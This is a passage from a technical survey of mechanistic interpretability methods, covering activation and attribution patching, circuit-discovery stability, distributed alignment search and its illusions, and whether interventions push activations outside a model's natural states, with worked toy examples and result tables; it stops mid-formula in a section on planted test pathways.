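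*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy circuit to show that removing parts one at a time can mislead. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its three parts are 1. One part equals the input x₂, and the other two both equal the input x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one part makes the output wrong on some inputs, which suggests that all three are necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output correct, so a search that removes one part at a time would keep all three parts when one is enough.

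Interactions also affect the common method of locating facts by restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of these joint patches with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak. The layers may perform a computation together, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole group and doesn't show that its middle layer stores the fact.

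### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where patching locates it. They used 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, then restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time to see which layers brought back the correct answer. They also edited each fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of a new, false answer.

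Layers with larger patching effects did not generally give better edits, which is evidence against the idea that facts are easiest to edit where patching locates them. The correlation between patching effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to only 94.8%.

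ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in these tests (58.5% on average), and the patching result still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

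They attribute this to information accumulating in the residual stream over many layers, which lets an edit at one layer override what other layers have written. Patching shows where the information is during a run, not where a change to the weights would work best.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch chose the 16 heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads along the difference of means made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

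They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Evidently, an optimized edit can introduce a behaviour at a location that has no special role in it. Ordinary patching is less prone to this problem because it inserts a value the model itself produced instead of searching for the value that works best.

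### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, which becomes expensive with thousands of heads or neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a patch changes an activation from a to a + δ, and M is the output measure, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) shows how quickly the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Two forward runs give δ for every site, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

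The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate along the whole patch. This assumption fails badly if a later component is saturated. Suppose the output depends on a number s through the logistic function, which levels off at 0 and 1, and a patch lowers s from 6 to −2. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, so the gradient there predicts a change of only −0.02.

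Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for the curvature:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. It would be enormous, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing all of H. The curvature has to include everything between the patched component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component alone and almost uncorrelated with it, which explains why earlier local corrections did poorly.

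For large patches, even the second-order estimate may be far off, so they also split the patch into smaller steps and add up the estimates. In the logistic example, one corrected step gives −0.10 and five give −0.92, much closer to the true value of −0.88.

The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model | Task | Gradient only | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
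|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing a larger number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M | Choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction removes 82% of the error for names in Llama after five steps. It hardly helps on facts, and in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang also propose using the size of the second-order term relative to the gradient estimate to flag unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

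Compute is another limitation. The correction reportedly takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, and the five-step version takes ten. Exact patching of a head takes only one forward pass, so the correction seems to save no compute when the sites are individual heads.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the gradient estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample exactly and add the median error to the estimates for the components they didn't patch. They use their remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same amount of time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

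Errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. Correcting for each head's typical error, learned from some prompts, reduced the error in its estimated average effect on new factual prompts by 75 to 79%. This looks more promising for facts than the second-order correction, although the two studies used different models and output measures. It also requires many prompts of the same kind before it saves enough computation to make up for the initial exact patches.

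### Circuits found on different inputs

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. The ACDC algorithm takes one connection at a time and replaces what it carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, the algorithm removes the connection. The result depends on the prompts and the order of removal, so two searches can produce different circuits.

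In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the circuits differ. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each model and word set, they ran ACDC three times on newly generated sequences, which gave 75 circuits in total.

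The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap was only 0.37 between circuits from different bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits was therefore due to repeating the search, not to separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.76 for different bands and 0.80 for the same band.

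The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. They started with the connections found in every condition and added those found in only one band. These additions raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism with many dispensable connections.

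The strongest contrary evidence is that some circuits transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected both mechanisms. The conclusion is therefore convincing for copying, at least at the level of connections between components. Rare and common words could still rely on different features inside the same component.

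On other tasks, a model may really rely on different connections for different inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, using numbers of one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much ablating them changed its performance. The rankings fell into about five groups, such as one for sums with a longer first number and another for sums with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points.

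Sun takes this as evidence that the model does not add in one consistent way. The accuracy gaps make that plausible, but the number of families depends on how strongly two rankings must correlate to count as equivalent. A cut-off of 0.6 gives five families, while 0.4 gives one. The rankings could also differ partly because the model fails more often on some sums. Running a circuit from one family on problems from another would test Sun's claim more directly.

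The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that using the looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend the strict test and suggest repeating the search on new samples, then keeping the connections that most runs select. Repeating the search this way raised accuracy by about 5 points in their experiments.

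## Patching a learned part of an activation

Patching a whole activation copies everything it contains, so it can't show which part carries a particular feature. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies along one or more chosen directions. Researchers often train these directions to make the patch as effective as possible, and the trained patch can then change the output more than copying the whole activation does. Much of this effect can come from the training, so a larger effect isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the direction carries the feature.

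### Patching along one direction

Let h_b be the activation in the base run, which receives the patch, and h_s the activation at the same site in the source run, which supplies it. Patching along a unit vector d gives

h′ = h_b + (d·h_s − d·h_b) d

The coordinate along d takes the source run's value, and everything perpendicular to d stays as it was. To patch k directions at once, one puts k perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix P:

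h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

If k equals the number of dimensions, this is whole-state patching.

The direction d can come from a probe or a difference of means. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead selects d based on the patch's effect.

### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Their simplest example is a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

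h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is positive, which happens only for the inputs (1, 1), where it is 0.08.

If h₁ stores x₁, copying h₁ from the run on the source input (1, 1) into the run on the base input (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". The patched output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". Patching along d = (0.94, 0.34) instead moves the activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), which raises the output to 0.08 and changes the answer to "true". The network therefore stores x₁ separately, along a direction 20° away from the first neuron.

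In a larger network, DAS searches for such a direction as follows:

1. Choose a site, a number of directions k, and one variable of the proposed algorithm.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the algorithm to work out the answer y that it would give if only this variable took its value from the source.
3. Start with random directions, patch along them, and compute the loss below.
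4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
5. Test the result on new pairs.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy of the intended answer, summed over the training pairs:

loss = −Σ log p(y | base input, patch along d)

When the patch changes one direction and the task has two answers, y is the source input's answer. In an example from *CausalGym*, the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators". DAS trains the patch to make the model continue the base with "are" instead of "is".

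Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to also learn how many directions to patch.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. In its first layer, DAS found directions for the two equality judgements with 100% accuracy on the training pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. On untrained networks, DAS failed when the network was small, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. DAS can therefore find directions that work in a large enough network even if the network has learned nothing.

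### An effect from two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can work for the wrong reason. For a patch to change the output, the base and source activations have to differ along d, and the output has to respond to changes along d. A direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts:

- A disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but the output ignores it.
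- A dormant direction can change the output, but the inputs never change it.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does not change the model's output. If d is the sum of the two, the difference between the two activations along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation, and some of that movement is along the dormant direction.

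Their toy network takes a number x and copies it to the output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Patching along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation, which becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been copied from the source run. But h₃ is unchanged, and the effect comes from setting h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces. This is a simple case of a hidden pathway, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies more generally.

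### The name task in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that this signal leads the name mover heads to select the other name. Copying the position signal from a source sentence with the first two names in the opposite order should therefore make the model favour the wrong name.

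They trained one DAS direction on the 3,072 hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little, and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the logit difference between the correct and wrong names each patch removed:

share removed = (base − patched) / base

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
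| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's hidden values reach the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so the matrix's null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. In the MLP, the readable part of the direction is what remains after removing its component in that null space. The residual stream has no such null space, so for that column the researchers used the part that three name mover heads can read.

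Patching the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, whereas patching the whole MLP state makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a component that can't change the MLP's output on its own. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

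The residual stream direction passed the same tests. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers' attention was most sensitive to, and the heads known to produce the position signal wrote to it. DAS can therefore also find a plausible direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream, because all information from earlier layers at that position passes through it.

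They report similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS directions in the MLPs could switch the answer from one city to another, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space component or patched the whole MLP. They showed that in layers 20 to 35, a change along a single direction closely approximates an edit by ROME, the editing method that Hase and colleagues tested. This change had almost no effect without its null-space component. This may explain why ROME can insert a fact at layers that patching does not identify as important.

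### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that good directions can fail the null-space test. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), which copies h₃. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃. Replacing the correct direction with this vector in the patching formula, with 1 and 5 as the inputs, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the patch's effect is lost.

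This result depends on the vector's length of 0.45, but the formula is meant for vectors of length one. In this example, rescaling the vector to length one removes the loss and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger.

But rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the illusory direction then also gives an output of 5 and passes. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. So the test can't identify the correct direction in the toy network with or without rescaling. The toy network is an extreme case, since its output can depend on only one direction, whereas the output of GPT-2's MLP can depend on 768.

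Wu and colleagues also object to using the logit difference as the measure. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. In this experiment, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

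The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a patch that always produced one particular answer. For the name task, they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The more basic disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's computation. Rotating the first two coordinates of the toy network by 45° makes the three hidden values contribute x, −x and x to the output. The illusory direction then looks like one of two working copies of x, and the −x contribution cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this reading for the toy network but doubt it for language models. They expect to find illusory directions in any MLP that lies between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain strong signals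 that cancel almost exactly.

Under either interpretation, the MLP direction isn't good evidence of where GPT-2 gets the position signal. On these sentences, the MLP as a whole doesn't pass on a signal that favours the wrong name. But changing the MLP's state along this direction can affect the model's choice.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The residual stream results contain another puzzle, since the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the output measure. As in attribution patching, the effect of the whole state is then roughly w·Δ. For a patch along d, the same linear approximation gives

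effect along d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular unit vectors d₁, d₂, … , the effects add up to that of the whole:

Σ (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·Δ) = w·Δ

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts have a negative effect in total.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The feature lies along (1, 0) by construction. The table shows how far each patch moves the activation and how much it changes the output.

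| Patch | Movement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the feature, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the gradient, (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Halfway between them, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest possible effect, even though it represents the feature less accurately than (1, 0) does. Its effect is larger because patching along it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs don't differ there. The perpendicular part has a negative effect because patching it would undo this movement.

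If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching only the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 0.5. This halfway direction is the combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues describe.

For an angle θ of less than 90° between w and Δ, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

best / whole = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

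At 45° the formula gives 1.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle in the readout, the model's last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. The angle predicted the largest effect they could find, with a typical error of 2 to 6% depending on the model.

### Changing only the training objective

The readout is a good test case because patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this total effect T. They trained DAS directions in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 combinations of model and task. With the usual cross-entropy loss, patching the direction had a larger effect than T in 1,103 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

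They then trained again from the same random directions, changing only the loss, which was now the squared difference between the patch's effect and T. The trained directions typically had effects within 3% of T. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the intended answer has a probability of 1, so it keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the patch has matched the source run. The excess at the readout therefore comes largely from the cross-entropy loss.

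This result doesn't seem to come from a confound in *CausalGym*'s agreement tasks, which often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Changing the noun might have weakened the effect of patching the whole state, but when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the median effects were almost the same, at 1.20 to 2.14 times T compared with 1.17 to 2.09.

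Testing on held-out examples doesn't reliably expose the excess either. On the two-name version of the name task, the effect stayed above T on new templates in all 13 cases. On some other tasks, it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

### Effects where the whole state has none

At most sites inside a network, whole-state patching has a smaller effect than T, because the output also depends on other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching, G, for different parts of the sentence and every second layer in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times T.

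Changing the loss to the squared error from T helped little here, because T is the wrong target for a site that transmits only part of the effect. Using G as the target instead brought the learned effects close to G. The design almost guarantees this, so the result shows that the objective controls the size of the effect but doesn't identify the right direction. The result for the difference of means is more informative, because that method isn't trained on the output and its effect was still close to G on every task in the comparison, which left out the name task.

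At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Because some sites might matter only in combination, the researchers had also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and kept the better result, which they call G*. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04 times T, but some were substantial. In the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", patching along the DAS direction at "very" in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.49 times T, while G* there was at most 0.042 times T.

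Many of these effects arise because the patch changes the attention weights of later heads. A head that gives a position almost no attention takes little information from it. Whole-state patching may leave this attention low, while a learned direction can raise it enough for the position's contents to affect the head's output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values in the base run, DAS lost 75% of its total effect at the 4,300 sites, while whole-state patching lost 10% of its total effect across all sites.

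### CausalGym's ranking of methods

On 29 grammatical tasks, *CausalGym* ranks methods by how much patching along their directions changes the odds between two answers. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and the difference of means 2.91.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After correcting the code, they retrained DAS on the 19 affected tasks at five model sizes, and it still exceeded whole-state patching on every task.

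The ranking therefore partly reflects which method is trained to produce a large effect. *CausalGym*'s own control supports this. It measures selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, with arbitrary answers as the control task. For Pythia-6.9B, DAS had a selectivity of 2.48, below the linear probe (3.79) and the difference of means (2.85). *Perturbation* (2026) states that DAS is on average less selective than even the difference of means, but in *CausalGym*'s summary table this holds only for the three largest models.

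A single large score can also be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues reported that their DAS direction for sentiment achieved 109.8% of the effect of whole-state patching in Pythia-1.4B. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with three random starts and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4%, so patching the direction may not have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

### A check for learned effects

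Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting the effect e of a learned direction:

1. Measure G*, the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its confidence interval.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
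3. If e is clearly positive but G* is not, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients.

One example is the word "cherished" in a short film review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 times T, while G* was 0.102 (0.093 to 0.110), a ratio of 8.5 (7.8 to 9.3). With attention fixed, the DAS direction's effect fell by 89%, to 0.09. Most of the apparent effect of this word therefore depends on a change in attention that whole-state patching doesn't produce.

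The check doesn't test whether the direction represents the intended feature. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching the whole state and patching along the illusory direction both give 5, so the ratio is 1 and the illusory direction passes. Their residual stream direction in GPT-2 small has a ratio of 1.14, although the other evidence suggests that the model uses it. A ratio above 1 is a reason to discount the size of an effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

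Whole-state patching also measures only the net effect of a site. If the model uses two features there and their effects cancel, the site will look unused. Inside the network, G* covers only the last token of each part of the sentence and at most two parts at once, so it can miss effects that depend on other tokens or on more than two parts together.

### Nonlinear maps

DAS finds only features that lie in a linear subspace. To look for other kinds, one can replace its rotation with an invertible nonlinear function φ. The patch applies φ to both activations, copies some of the resulting coordinates from source to base, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹.

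Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ, this procedure can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every input produces a different activation at each layer;
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
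- the network solves the task.

If an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough function can determine the base and source inputs and convert the patched coordinates into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. A perfect score is then no evidence of how the network computes its answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on the name task and tested them on held-out examples. The maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

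Nonlinear maps can also remove differences in results between layers. In a small network for the equality task, linear maps worked well in the first layer but much worse in the third, which seems to show where the network makes the equality judgements. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

Restricting DAS to linear maps avoids this problem but may miss features that a network stores nonlinearly. This limitation may matter little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation for a variable in its computation. The circles that represent days and months aren't exceptions, because a circle lies in a plane and DAS can patch two directions at once.

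But the restriction doesn't prevent inflated effects, because a single direction can produce them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore reports only how far the effect of patching its DAS subspace exceeds that of patching a random subspace and a baseline for what a patch can achieve without the proposed mechanism. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of input, which would be unexpected if DAS had merely fitted the training task.

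## Checking whether an intervention leaves the model's natural states

In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, a patch produced the right output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Other patched or steered activations may also be unlike any the model produces naturally, although this often makes no difference. Measuring how far the new activation lies from natural ones works poorly for finding the harmful cases.

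### Combining two natural states

Patching along a direction takes one coordinate from the source run and the rest from the base run. Both runs' activations are natural, but their combination may not be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of natural states that fill a disc of radius r. If the first coordinate comes from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the patched state is (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre.

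A box whose sides are parallel to the patched coordinates is provably the only convex region where patching a coordinate from one state into another never produces a state outside the region. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of another, whereas in a disc a large first coordinate rules out a large second one. This result shows only that any other convex region contains some pairs of states that produce a patched state outside it. For two random points on the edge of the disc, the patched state is as likely to land inside as outside.

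Patching a component's whole output doesn't mix coordinates within it, but it still combines that output with activations from a different prompt elsewhere in the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the consequence by comparing the effect of disrupting a component in the clean run with the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run:

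interaction = (clean − disrupted) − (restored − corrupted)

The interaction is zero if the later computation is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with the difference between the two prompts, both at the component and in the activations that bypass it. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of attention heads from disrupting and restoring were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name task, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. This is another reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

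### How far common interventions go

Grant and colleagues measured how far altered activations diverge from natural ones under three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching with DAS. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the first two and another Llama-based model for DAS. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. The baseline was the distance between natural activations and the natural activations that the intervention was meant to imitate. The divergence exceeded this baseline for all three methods, including the difference of means, which moves activations along only one direction.

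In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared SAE reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of activations differ in mean and covariance. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the corresponding distances were 1.99 and 0.22. Putting the reconstructions back into the larger model raised its prediction loss by about 0.20.

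How abnormal an intervention's effect looks depends on the comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random points at the same distance from the original activation did. The gap was generally smaller when the random points had the same covariance as real activations.

Requiring an exact match with a natural state would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering with a difference of means almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces, so even a tiny, inconsequential change would fail the test.

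### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim the researcher wants to make. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the later computation. Suppose the next layer takes the activation (h₁, h₂) and computes h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding (1, 1) to the activation may produce a state that never occurs naturally, but both results stay the same.

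Divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together on natural inputs, but later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching a small positive value into the second coordinate while the first is large creates an unnatural combination, but the output doesn't change.

A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and thereby undermines the claim. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units:

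u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the three units is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effect of adding this difference to the class B states.

| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
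| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions change the answer to A. For the first class B state, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is zero in all four natural states. For the second, it comes from u₁, which also produces the answer for a natural class A state. The same vector can therefore work through a hidden pathway on one input and a normal unit on another, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

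Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered state onto the region between the natural class A states. The answer for the first class B state then no longer changes to A, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the projection is too strict a test in this network, because it also removes the success that came from u₁. It turns both altered states into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states, and the sum for that average is 0.

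A hidden pathway can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context value to the network. On the natural class B states, the network answers C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but after the intervention that activates u₃, it answers C at any value above 0.75. A researcher who tested only values of 0.75 or below would miss the side effect.

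Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An intervention that works through u₃ is good evidence that the network contains a pathway that can produce A, but it isn't evidence that the network normally uses that pathway. Even a null-space change can mislead someone studying the individual terms of a calculation. For example, adding (1, 1) leaves h₁ − h₂ unchanged but changes both h₁ and h₂.

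### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks: choosing between "is" and "are", and choosing between "he" and "she".

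Each planted unit responds to one direction u in the input x of a later MLP:

unit = max(0, u·x − b)

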